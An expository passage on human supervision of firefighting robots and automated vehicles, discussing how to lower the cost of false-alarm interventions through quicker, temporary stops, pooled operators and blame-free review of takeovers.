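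The experiments with several vehicles can't answer this question, because participants worked in short sessions without colleagues who could lose confidence in them over months. Research on false alerts from machines offers only an analogy. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off their emergency brake assistant because it brakes unnecessarily when cars join the motorway in front of them. They sometimes forget to switch it back on, which increases the risk of an accident. Saghafian and colleagues likewise recommend that designers avoid overcautious systems, such as emergency brakes with many false alerts, to keep operators vigilant.

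Useless warnings can thus keep people from benefiting from a useful one, and people might respond to a colleague's warnings in the same way. But they can ask a colleague what is wrong, and the colleague can learn from the conversation. A robot will obey the hundredth unnecessary order as promptly as the first unless someone has programmed it not to.

A fire brigade may also restrict an operator's authority after too many unneeded interventions. Herrmann thinks managers should specify who may intervene and under what conditions, but he reports no case in which an organisation took authority away for this reason. If the brigade then lets the robot make more decisions alone, people lose control over the moral ones, but they may gain some control if a better operator takes over the supervision.

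### Making false alarms cost less

Making interventions quicker can help more than making them rarer. If A's interventions took 30 seconds instead of two minutes, A's hit rate would rise from 27% to 57%. Halving the number of false alarms would raise it only to 38%. The gain from quicker interventions would disappear if their convenience led A to intervene four times as often.

Herrmann recommends that people be able to start and end an intervention quickly and undo its effects, and that the display always show whether the person or the machine is in control. He also wants interventions to be temporary, and for the truck drivers he suggests a button that suspends the brake assistant for a set time, after which it switches back on and signals that it has. A firefighting robot could have a similar button that stops it for 20 seconds and then lets it continue unless the operator decides otherwise.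 An operator who saw something suspicious could then check it without taking over the whole task. A timed stop would be unsuitable if the operator had stopped the robot in front of a collapsing floor and then got distracted, so the robot would also need a separate stop that lasts until someone cancels it.

A pause before taking over might also prevent some false alarms. Saghafian and colleagues cite research in which skilled operators were better at delaying unnecessary interventions, and the experienced participants in the tunnels behaved this way too. Suppose A watches for ten seconds before each intervention, and this avoids half of the false alarms without losing any hits. If the ten seconds take up all of A's attention, the hit rate rises from 27% to 36% with two-minute interventions, but only from 57% to 59% with 30-second ones. The pause is therefore most useful when interventions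 take a long time. An operator shouldn't wait at all when a few seconds can decide whether someone lives.

Brigades can also organise the work so that each false alarm displaces less other work. The drone study grouped the drones into teams so that people could direct a team instead of managing each drone. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) found that supervision of automated cars joining motorways scales better when operators serve a larger region together, because one operator can step in while another is busy. If two operators like A shared their robots and each intervention took 30 seconds, the hit rate would be 69% instead of 57%, by the same kind of calculation as before.

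Operators still don't learn from any of this which of their interventions were unneeded. Herrmann recommends recording interventions, their effects and the reasons for them, and discussing them in teams. He notes that many employees will dare to reject a machine's result only if their organisation supports them, which is a good reason not to punish false alarms. A brigade could record takeovers automatically and ask about the reasons after the fire, so that nobody has to write a justification while a robot is waiting.

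Such a review should cover hits and misses as well as false alarms, since criticizing only false alarms can make operators slower to intervene. It may also show that the robot needs changing, which Herrmann suggests when people keep making the same intervention. If five operators have all stopped a robot unnecessarily at the same kind of staircase, improving the information the robot gives them about staircases would be better than retraining all five.
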